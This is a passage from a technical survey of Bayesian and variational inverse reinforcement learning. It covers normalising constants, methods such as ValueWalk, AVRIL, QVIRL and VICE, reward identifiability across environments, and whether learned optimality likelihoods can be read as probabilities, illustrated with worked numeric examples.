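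Each factor in the product is p(τ_i) exp(R_φ(τ_i)) / Z(φ), as before. The denominator is the evidence for the demonstrations:

p(D) = ∫ p(φ) ∏_i p(τ_i | O_{1:T} = 1; φ) dφ.

### Two marginal likelihoods

Z(φ) and p(D) are both marginal likelihoods, but Z(φ) sums over trajectories for a fixed reward, while p(D) sums over rewards for fixed demonstrations. Z(φ) therefore does not depend on the demonstrations. To compare two rewards, we need Z(φ) for each, but not p(D), which is the same for both.

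Suppose a driver makes five trips, four over the bridge and one through the tunnel. The bridge's optimality likelihood is 1, and the tunnel's is 1, 0.25 or 0.01, each with equal prior probability.

| Tunnel's optimality likelihood | Z(φ) | Probability of the five trips | Posterior | Posterior without Z(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 25.5% | 79.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.082 | 66.8% | 19.8% |
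| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.010 | 7.8% | 0.8% |

The evidence p(D) is 0.041, the average of the third column. If we leave out Z(φ), the most probable reward is the one under which the driver has no preference, the same error as in the joint fit.

Adding φ to the graphical model as one more random variable can easily lead to this error. Suppose we draw a reward and a trip at random, toss the coins, and keep only the runs in which every coin lands heads. Bayes' rule then gives p(φ | τ, O_{1:T} = 1) ∝ p(φ) exp(R_φ(τ)), without Z(φ). Trips get all heads more often under lenient rewards, so these rewards are overrepresented among the runs we keep. To get the correct posterior, we must draw the reward first and then draw trips for that reward until one gets all heads. The prior then describes our beliefs about a driver whose trips we already know to be optimal.

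### Why the posterior is hard to compute

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a posterior by repeatedly proposing a new φ and accepting or rejecting it according to the ratio of its posterior density to that of the current φ. p(D) cancels in this ratio, but Z(φ) does not. Hoegerman and Losey therefore call reward learning "doubly intractable". The causal likelihood replaces Z(φ) with soft values, but these also change with every proposal, so each proposal requires solving a control problem under either likelihood. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) adds that when the number of reward types is also unknown, the computation grows with both the number of trajectories and the number of types.

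Many Bayesian methods, beginning with Ramachandran and Amir's in 2007, assume a slightly different demonstrator, called Boltzmann-rational:

p(a | s, r) = exp(κ Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(κ Q*(s, b)).

Q*(s, a) is the ordinary value of an action, assuming that every later action is the best one, and κ sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. A Boltzmann-rational driver therefore chooses noisily at each junction but plans as if all later choices will be perfect. In the example with four routes to a hotel, this driver takes the river road 73 percent of the time when κ = 1, compared with 61 percent in the maximum entropy model. The percentages differ because Q* values the hill road only by the best route that follows it, even though the road leads to two good streets.

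Computing Q* for each proposed reward is still expensive. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this step by proposing values and computing the reward from them:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q*(s', b)].

This takes one step instead of a full planning run. The reward then determines the prior probability, and the values determine the likelihood. Dvijotham and Todorov's OptV used the same shortcut by fitting values before costs.

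On a grid with 144 states, the new method, ValueWalk, took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, while Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm took 246 seconds. Part of the gain came from a better proposal method, which cut the older algorithm's time to 18 seconds.

Posterior samples of the reward can reveal ambiguities that a single estimate hides. In a 3 by 3 grid, an expert walked to a final square with a true reward of 10. The posterior also allowed mildly negative rewards for that square if other squares had negative rewards too, because the expert might have gone there to escape them.

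Summarising the posterior by its mean can be misleading. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports Choi and Kim's finding that the best policy for the mean reward may contradict the demonstrations. For example, suppose the bridge is better by 1 with probability 0.8, and the tunnel by 10 with probability 0.2. On average the tunnel is better by 1.2, although the bridge is probably the better route. Taking the tunnel maximises expected reward under this posterior but is a poor prediction of what the driver will do.

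### A finite set of tasks

With a short list of candidate rewards, the learner can calculate the posterior directly. Let each candidate be a task ψ with its own reward. The probability that a trajectory served task ψ is

p(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ)) / Z(ψ).

In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) apply this formula to reuse a robot's past attempts as training data. An attempt to lift a block may fail but push the block into a drawer, which makes it useful for learning the drawer task. Their method infers a task for each past attempt, then trains the robot's policy on the relabelled attempts.

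A simpler rule would assign each attempt to the task under which it earned the most reward. This fails when one task is easier than another. Suppose there are two tasks with equal prior probability and only two possible attempts, which undirected behaviour produces equally often.

| Attempt | Reward under the easy task | Reward under the hard task | Probability of the easy task without Z(ψ) | Probability of the easy task with Z(ψ) |
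|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −6 | 99% | 86% |
| Second | −2 | −4 | 88% | 23% |

If we don't divide by Z(ψ), both attempts are assigned to the easy task, and the robot gets no data for the hard one. Z(ψ) is 0.252 for the easy task and 0.010 for the hard one, so dividing by it shows that the second attempt is poor for the easy task but good for the hard one.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot whose tasks were to run at different target speeds. They added a constant to the reward for one task and trained policies on the relabelled data. When they left out Z(ψ), larger constants produced worse policies. Including Z(ψ) cancelled the constant's effect.

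*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) infers a true reward from the imperfect one a designer wrote down. Its normalising constant has a similar role, preventing the method from favouring rewards that merely raise the score of every trajectory.

In practice, Eysenbach and colleagues estimate Z(ψ) by averaging exp(R_ψ) over the current batch of past experience, and consider only the tasks the robot was attempting in that batch. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. It also means that each attempt is compared with the robot's other attempts instead of with undirected behaviour.

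On six goal-reaching problems, the method learned at least as fast as every other relabelling rule tested. But assigning tasks at random was also competitive, so some of the benefit may come from reusing data. Inferring the tasks mattered more when the policy learned by copying demonstrations whose task labels had been removed. Without it, copying all the demonstrations did no better than acting at random.

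### Variational inference over rewards

When the possible rewards are too numerous to list, variational methods choose a distribution q(r) from a convenient family and maximise the bound

E_q[log p(D | r)] − D(q ‖ p(r)) ≤ log p(D).

The gap between this bound and log p(D) is the divergence from q to the true posterior. Unlike the bound on log Z(φ) in the causal version, this bound should be as high as possible, because it bounds the evidence for the demonstrations. In the five-trip example, log p(D) is −3.20. The bound equals this value when q is the exact posterior, but is only −3.60 when q puts all its probability on the middle reward.

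As with EM, the guarantee fails if an estimate of log Z is too low.

### AVRIL: one value function for all rewards

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, in which a neural network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution q for the reward at each state or state-action pair. The prior is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the method assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational.

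The exact bound would require the optimal values for every reward drawn from q. AVRIL instead trains a single value network Q alongside q and ties the two together. Each recorded step, with next state s' and next action a', contributes

log p(a | s, Q) − D(q(r(s, a)) ‖ p(r(s, a))) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a')).

The last term requires the reward implied by the value network to be likely under q. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this joint training "theoretically suspect", because one value function cannot represent a whole distribution of rewards. The first term no longer averages over rewards, so the objective is not a lower bound on log p(D).

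The width of q then depends heavily on λ. If the implied reward is zero, for example, the best variance is 1 − λ, which falls to zero at λ = 1. This variance stays the same however many demonstrations there are, whereas a true posterior would narrow as data accumulate.

On intensive-care records, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics with higher accuracy than five other methods. The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, as one would expect. On three standard control problems, AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level with at most 15 trajectories. It trains on these problems in 1 to 5 minutes, compared with 2 to 19 hours for ValueWalk.

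AVRIL's uncertainty estimates are less reliable. On the 3 by 3 grid, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues found that its posterior was much too narrow in some states, and that the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under it. They attribute this to the single value function, which ignores uncertainty about the values. The original version also learns nothing about the reward of a state that no demonstration visits, even when the demonstrator's detour around it is informative.

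### QVIRL: a distribution over values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) places the approximating distribution on the optimal values instead. In small problems, its method, QVIRL, uses a joint Gaussian distribution over all the values. In continuous problems, it uses a Gaussian process, which gives a joint Gaussian distribution over the values at any finite set of states and actions. The correlations these distributions capture are essential because choices reveal only differences between values, and because the value of one state depends on the values of the states that follow.

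The reward distribution again follows from the formula for r(s, a) above. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL combines the variables two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, and training minimises

−Σ_{(s,a) in D} log E_q[p(a | s, Q*)] + D(q_R ‖ p(r)),

where q_R is the distribution of rewards implied by q.

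Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested the result on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of up to five steps. For comparison, they used ValueWalk to draw samples from the true posterior.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

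QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward about as often as they should, but AVRIL's do not, even though λ was tuned in AVRIL's favour on separate grids. QVIRL represents extreme cases less well. When each method chose a cautious policy, the average return in the worst tenth of cases was 49.7 for QVIRL and 62.1 for ValueWalk.

QVIRL can also learn from raw images. On the video games Pong and Space Invaders, it scored 19.7 and 701, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single value function. QVIRL assigned much higher probability than IQ-Learn to the expert's actions in demonstrations it had not seen. These tests do not show whether QVIRL's reward uncertainty is accurate, because no exact posterior is available for the games.

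The training objective averages each action's probability over q before taking the logarithm, whereas the variational bound averages the log-probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the resulting likelihood term is at least as large as the one in the bound, so the objective may exceed log p(D). Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues describe the objective only as similar to the bound.

The difference can matter when there is plenty of data. Suppose a driver takes the bridge on 80 percent of trips in an unlimited record. With κ = 1, the true posterior narrows to a reward difference of 1.39 between the routes. But any q whose average prediction is 80 percent fits the record equally well under QVIRL's loss, and the divergence term favours a wide one. If the prior for the difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, QVIRL's approximation for the average probability gives a mean of 2.3 and a standard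 deviation of 2.4. The grid experiments had at most 25 recorded actions for 64 states, so they could not test this case.

QVIRL also assumes that κ, the demonstrator's reliability, is known. When Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested wrong values of κ, slightly underestimating it did less harm than overestimating it. In continuous problems, the loss has an additional weight on the divergence term, so Bayes' rule alone no longer determines the balance between prior and data.

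### Rewards that are themselves random

In the methods above, each action has a fixed expected reward that the learner does not know. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that vary from one occasion to the next. More demonstrations reduce the learner's uncertainty about a reward, but not this variation.

The approximating family gives the reward for each state and action its own distribution, which can be Gaussian, skewed or described by its quantiles. The policy maximises a measure of risk, such as the average of the worst 5 percent of returns, plus an entropy bonus.

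The likelihood compares whole distributions of returns. Let F_E(z) be the probability that the demonstrator's return is at most z, and F_π(z) the same probability for the learned policy. A good reward should make low returns no more likely for the demonstrator than for the policy, so the method penalises violations of this condition:

L(r) = ∫ max(F_E(z) − F_π(z), 0) dz, with p(D | r) ∝ exp(−L(r)).

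Substituting this likelihood into the variational bound means minimising E_q[L(r)] + D(q ‖ p(r)). Wu, Zhao and Wu treat the normalising constant of p(D | r) as independent of r, and drop it. In general it does depend on r, and without it, a reward that contains no information about the demonstrator can minimise the objective. If every action's reward has the same standard normal distribution as the prior, the demonstrator and the policy have identical returns, and both terms are zero, their lowest possible value. Such a reward is compatible with every possible data set, so a proper normalising constant would penalise it, as Z(φ) does in the maximum entropy model. The informative rewards in the experiments must therefore depend partly on the training procedure.

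In one experiment, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid could go to a goal with a reliable reward or one with a variable reward. The agent was risk-averse and chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method located both goals and identified the variability of the second goal's reward. This inference depends on the attitude to risk that the method assumes, because an agent that avoids a goal may expect less reward there.

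A second data set came from mice that moved freely while researchers measured their dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The average rewards inferred from behaviour alone correlated with average dopamine levels at about 0.3, and the skewed family matched best.

The method imitated risk-averse simulated robots well from ten demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it scored 3,469, compared with 2,828 for copying actions directly and 3,540 for the demonstrator. With fixed rewards and a different set of demonstrations, it scored 7,779 on the same robot, well below the demonstrator's 12,175.

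These scores do not test whether the width of q is right, and that width has two meanings in the method. The derivation treats q as a posterior over an unknown reward, but the algorithm draws a fresh reward from q at every step, as if the reward varied. Suppose an agent repeats an action 100 times, and q gives the reward for that action a standard deviation of 1. If the reward varies independently each time, the total has a standard deviation of 10. If the reward is fixed but unknown, the same error is added every time, and the standard deviation is 100. Wu, Zhao and Wu leave correlations between the rewards of different states and actions to future work, so the method may also understate uncertainty about a trajectory that passes through many similar states.

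## Can a learned optimality likelihood be read as a probability?

More demonstrations make a learner more certain about only some aspects of the reward. Some changes to the reward leave the probability of every possible demonstration the same, so no amount of data can rule them out. These changes still alter the optimality likelihood exp(r_φ(s, a)), so it is doubtful that a fitted likelihood is the probability of anything.

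### Different likelihoods, same behaviour

Adding the same constant to every reward rescales Z(φ) and all the optimality likelihoods, but it leaves behaviour unchanged if every trajectory has the same length. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, gives the same condition.

For a single decision, the data still determine the ratio of any two likelihoods, but over several steps they do not. In the earlier example with four routes to a hotel, we can move a penalty of 1 from the river road to both streets at its end without changing any route's total reward. We can also use the driver's action probabilities as the optimality likelihoods.

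| Optimality likelihood | Original | Penalty moved | Action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 0.37 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Hill road | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Quiet street | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Market street | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Each side street | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Z(φ) | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.25 |

All three columns predict exactly the same behaviour, with 53.4 percent of trips using the river road and the quiet street. Yet the river road's likelihood is 2.7 times the hill road's in the first column, 7.4 times in the second and 1.5 times in the third.

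The general form of these changes, for the causal version, is

r'_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + ψ_t(s) − E[ψ_{t+1}(s')],

where the potential ψ is any function of state and time that is zero after the last step. It raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount, ψ_t(s). As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the policy depends only on differences between actions, so it does not change. Moving the penalty corresponds to ψ = −1 at the end of the river road and 0 elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the converse for a fixed horizon: if two rewards produce the same behaviour, they differ only by a potential and by changes to states and actions that never occur.

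Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much freedom remains when the horizon is infinite and the discount factor is γ. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v(s), exactly one reward produces both the policy π and the soft value v. With a temperature of 1 and no action prior, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

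With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 values. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy has only 40 independent numbers. This leaves 10 reward values free, one for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

The ambiguity arises because every optimality variable in the data equals 1. As in the earlier simulation, the learner's data include only the trips we kept. The mix of routes can be the same whether we keep 6.3 percent of trips or 25 percent, and whether we discard trips at the first step or the second.

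### What a second environment adds

Suppose roadworks divert traffic so that both roads from the station end at the same junction, and the streets after it no longer affect the choice of road. The driver would then take the river road on 73 percent of trips under the original likelihoods, 88 percent with the penalty moved and 61 percent under the action probabilities, so the driver's choices would distinguish the three explanations. A driver with a discount factor of zero would make the same choices even without the diversion, because later streets would not affect them.

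Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two experts who share a reward determine that reward up to a constant if the experts' dynamics or discount factors differ enough. Each policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of that expert's unknown soft values. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates the reward and leaves |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022), the experts differ enough exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, which a computer can check.

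Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, six runs from different starting points all reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not find the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, every run recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before.

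Observing one expert with a deadline can replace observing a second expert. If the reward does not change over time, an agent with one step left acts on the same reward as an agent with ten, but has less future to consider. Cao and colleagues show that this difference is enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the learner knows the reward at the end, the agent can reach all states in the same number of steps, and its actions have sufficiently varied effects. The result does not apply to the two-step taxi trips because the driver reaches each junction at only one point in the trip.

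Some preferences cannot be learned by observing any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with a variable that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, such as the weather. We cannot learn from a driver's routes how much the driver dislikes rain in itself, because no choice of road changes the weather.

The learner also has to know the discount factors. In a small test problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that every pair of assumed discount factors yielded a reward, unique up to a constant, that explained both policies. About 40 percent of these rewards performed poorly on new tasks.

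Even with known discount factors, a second environment that is nearly identical to the first adds little information about the reward. Each environment has a space of reward changes that do not affect behaviour there. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much two environments differ by the principal angles between these spaces, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. Both spaces contain the constant changes, so the smallest angle is always zero. The larger the second-smallest angle, the better the learned reward works in a third environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that similar environments still guarantee that a reward learned in one works in the other.

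None of these methods recovers the constant, except, as Rolland and colleagues note, when the reward is built from features that cannot represent a constant. The level then depends on the choice of features as well as on the behaviour, so it is still not a measured probability.

### Choosing when an event should happen

If the binary variable stands for a real event, such as a robot reaching its target, its probability has a definite value. Fu and colleagues call this variable e_t and build their method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), around it. The agent need not observe the event. A cleaning robot, for example, never receives confirmation that a room is clean and can only estimate the probability from its sensors.

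The user chooses when the event should happen. Conditioning on the event at every step is the ALL query, which gives the ordinary maximum entropy model. The AT query conditions on the event at one specified step. The ANY query conditions on at least one occurrence and needs a new backward recursion:

β_t(s, a) = p(e_t = 1 | s, a) + p(e_t = 0 | s, a) Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) β_{t+1}(s').

The event either happens now, or does not happen now and happens later. This exact version is optimistic about random outcomes in the same way as before, so Fu and colleagues also derive a variational version that keeps the dynamics fixed.

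The ANY recursion contains p(e_t = 0 | s, a), which is 1 − p(e_t = 1 | s, a), so multiplying every event probability by the same factor can change the policy. Suppose a robot has two steps and two plans, and the plans are equally likely a priori. If it waits near the target, the event has probability 0.55 at each step. If it walks to the target, the probability is 0.1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second.

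| Query | Probability if it waits | Probability if it walks | How often it walks | How often it walks if all event probabilities are ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.30 | 0.09 | 23% | 23% |
| AT the second step | 0.55 | 0.90 | 62% | 62% |
| ANY | 0.80 | 0.91 | 53% | 48% |

Under the ANY query, the robot prefers to walk when the reward is at its original level and to wait when it is at the lower level. Knowing the reward only up to a constant is therefore not enough for this query.

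The ANY policy also keeps acting to bring about the event after it may already have happened. Fu and colleagues show how to avoid this with a forward pass that tracks the probability that the event has already happened. The correction is unnecessary if the task ends when the event occurs.

In their first experiments, Fu and colleagues set the event probabilities by hand to fall with distance from a goal. In Lobber, a simulated arm throws a block at a target. The average distance from the target was similar under the ANY and ALL queries (0.61 and 0.59), but the minimum distance was smaller under ANY (0.25, compared with 0.36 under ALL). This fits the purpose of the ANY query, which does not penalise the time before the block arrives. The results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, are harder to interpret, because the minimum distance reported for ALL (2.01) is larger than the average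 (1.33).

### Learning an event from examples of success

VICE can also learn the event probability from success states, which are states in which the event happened. Fu and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, in which the agent had to move through a maze seen from above (1,000 success states), walk a four-legged "ant" to a point three metres away (500), and push an object to a goal with a robot arm (10,000). One comparison method trained a classifier once, on success states and states from a random policy, and used its output as the reward. Another based the reward on the true event, giving the agent 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

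| Final distance from the goal, ANY query | Classifier trained once | VICE | True event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the fixed classifier on all three tasks, which supports drawing the negative examples from the current policy. It also had lower average distances than training on the true event on the two harder tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned probability, which rises as the agent approaches the goal, while the true event gives no signal until the agent arrives. The advantage over the true event on Ant is uncertain because each task had five runs and the results varied widely between them.

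The ANY results leave a gap in the argument, because the ANY query needs the absolute level of the event probabilities and success states alone do not determine it. By Bayes' rule, a state's frequency among the successes is proportional to its event probability times its overall frequency, so halving every event probability would not change the distribution of examples. VICE therefore sets the level by comparing the examples with the current policy, and that level need not match how often the event really happens. This may have mattered little in practice, since the final distances under the ALL query were within 0.03 of those in the table.

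### Learning from failures

To determine the level, the learner needs examples in which the variable is 0. Their likelihood is

p(O_t = 0 | s, a) = 1 − exp(r_φ(s, a)).

In the earlier example, the driver made 80 trips over the bridge and 20 through the tunnel. Let O = 1 mean that the driver arrived on time, as on all of these trips. If the driver tried both routes equally often, these trips show only that the bridge's optimality likelihood is four times the tunnel's. If we also have a record of 20 late trips over the bridge and 80 through the tunnel, the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2. If the record instead contains 720 late bridge trips and 780 late tunnel trips, they are 0.1 and 0.025, with the same ratio.

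If some routes are labelled 1 and others 0, the learner can maximise the probability of each label given its route, which is ordinary classification and does not need Z(φ). When all labels are 1, a reward of zero everywhere is a trivial solution. A single route labelled 0 rules it out, because that route's log-likelihood would be log(1 − exp(0)), which is minus infinity.

A failure is more informative where the model assigns success a high probability. The derivative of log(1 − exp(r)) with respect to r is −exp(r)/(1 − exp(r)), which is −9 when the likelihood exp(r) is 0.9 and −0.11 when it is 0.1.

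The label must also match what the learner observes. If a whole trip counts as a failure when at least one step fails, the probability of failure is 1 − exp(R_φ(τ)), not the product of the failure probabilities for each step. In the table of three explanations, the route over the river road and the quiet street fails 86 percent of the time in the first two columns and 47 percent in the third. Labels for whole trips could therefore distinguish the third column from the first two, but distinguishing the first from the second would take a label for each step.

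The record has to include the same fraction of successes as of failures. If half of the late trips in the first record were missing, the estimates would rise from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.89 and 0.33, and even their ratio would be wrong. If the labels are missing, the absolute level of the probabilities again can't be recovered, as with demonstrations of unknown quality.

### Two optimality variables

A time step can have more than one optimality variable. Kinose and Taniguchi (2019), in *Integration of Imitation Learning using GAIL and Reinforcement Learning using Task-achievement Rewards*, use one for completing a task and another for resembling an expert. Given the state and action, the two variables are independent, so their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Conditioning on both gives a problem with reward

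r(s, a) + log D(s, a),

where r is the task reward and D is the output of the discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an adversarial method that learns a policy without recovering a reward.

Kinose and Taniguchi tested the method on a simulated arm with seven joints. The task reward showed only whether the goal was currently met, and the score is the number of steps out of 100 on which it was. With five demonstrations, the results were:

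| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL alone | Copying, then reinforcement learning | Both variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 70.0 | 58.4 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Striker | 41.2 | 22.3 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| Thrower | 87.0 | 57.2 | 84.5 | 86.6 |

The task reward helped most on Striker, where the demonstrator was poor. With 15 demonstrations the Striker score fell to 67.8, and Kinose and Taniguchi suspect that imitating an imperfect expert limited the agent's performance. They suggest reducing the weight on imitation as training proceeds. All scores come from the best policy found during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

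Neither variable's probability has a natural level here. With a task reward of 0 or 1, exp(r) exceeds one at the goal. Subtracting 1 from the reward fixes this, but then a step that misses the goal is "optimal" with probability 0.37, a number that depends only on the units of reward. D is a real probability, but it is the probability that an action from a mixture of the expert's and the agent's data came from the expert, not that the action is optimal. If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so reading D as the probability of optimality would make the agent's actions optimal only half the time.

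### Is the exponential the only choice?

Suppose p(O_t = 1 | s, a) = f(r(s, a)) for some continuous, increasing function f. If the probability that all steps are optimal depends only on the total reward, then f(r_1)f(r_2) must depend only on r_1 + r_2. The only such functions are f(r) = C exp(r/α), where C and α are constants. The temperature α sets the units of reward, and C scales the probability by a factor that the demonstrations don't determine.

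Other choices of likelihood lack this property. Toussaint and Storkey rescaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1, so they could use the optimality variable only once per trajectory. Some policy search methods treat a trajectory's total reward as a probability density. Levine calls this a "pseudo-likelihood" and objects that it does not correspond directly to a well-defined probabilistic model.

A classifier such as D usually applies the logistic function to a score u, giving a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The score can be any number, so it needs no upper limit at zero. Raising u from −6 to −4 multiplies the probability by 7.3, almost as much as with the exponential, but raising it from 4 to 6, where success is already nearly certain, multiplies it by only 1.02.

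The logarithm of any positive event probability can serve as a reward, so a logistic model with score u is also an exponential model with reward r = −log(1 + exp(−u)). The choice between the two forms matters when the learner restricts the form of the reward. If r is a weighted sum of features, the conditional objective is concave and the fitted model's expected feature totals match those in the demonstrations. Neither property generally holds if u is the weighted sum instead.

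### Can the variable be deleted?

An optimality likelihood learned from ordinary demonstrations can be read as a probability, as the undirected version of the model showed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give further support for this by proving that fitting a set of policies directly by maximum likelihood is equivalent to fitting rewards of the form log π with the causal objective. In that case, the "optimality likelihood" is the probability of the action, as in the third column of the table of explanations. The data give no reason to prefer calling it the probability that the action was optimal.

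The variable may be worth keeping because it could help people specify tasks. Levine suggests that interpreting reward as the log probability of an event could make reward functions easier to design and understand, but leaves this to future work. Fu and colleagues argue that choosing an event and saying when it should happen is more intuitive than tuning arbitrary numbers. A user can also check an event probability against labelled outcomes, but can't check a reward of −0.7 this way. The experiments by Fu and colleagues support learning events from examples and choosing the query to suit the task, but they did not test whether people specify tasks better this way. In the first experiments, they set the probabilities by hand as exponentials of distance, which a designer could equally have written as ordinary rewards.

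We can express even the ANY query without the variable e_t by adding a "finished" state that the agent enters with probability p(e_t = 1 | s, a) at each step, and conditioning on the agent reaching it by the end. But the event probability then becomes part of the dynamics, so adding a constant to its logarithm changes the problem. The user therefore needs an actual probability, which they cannot get from demonstrations of success alone.
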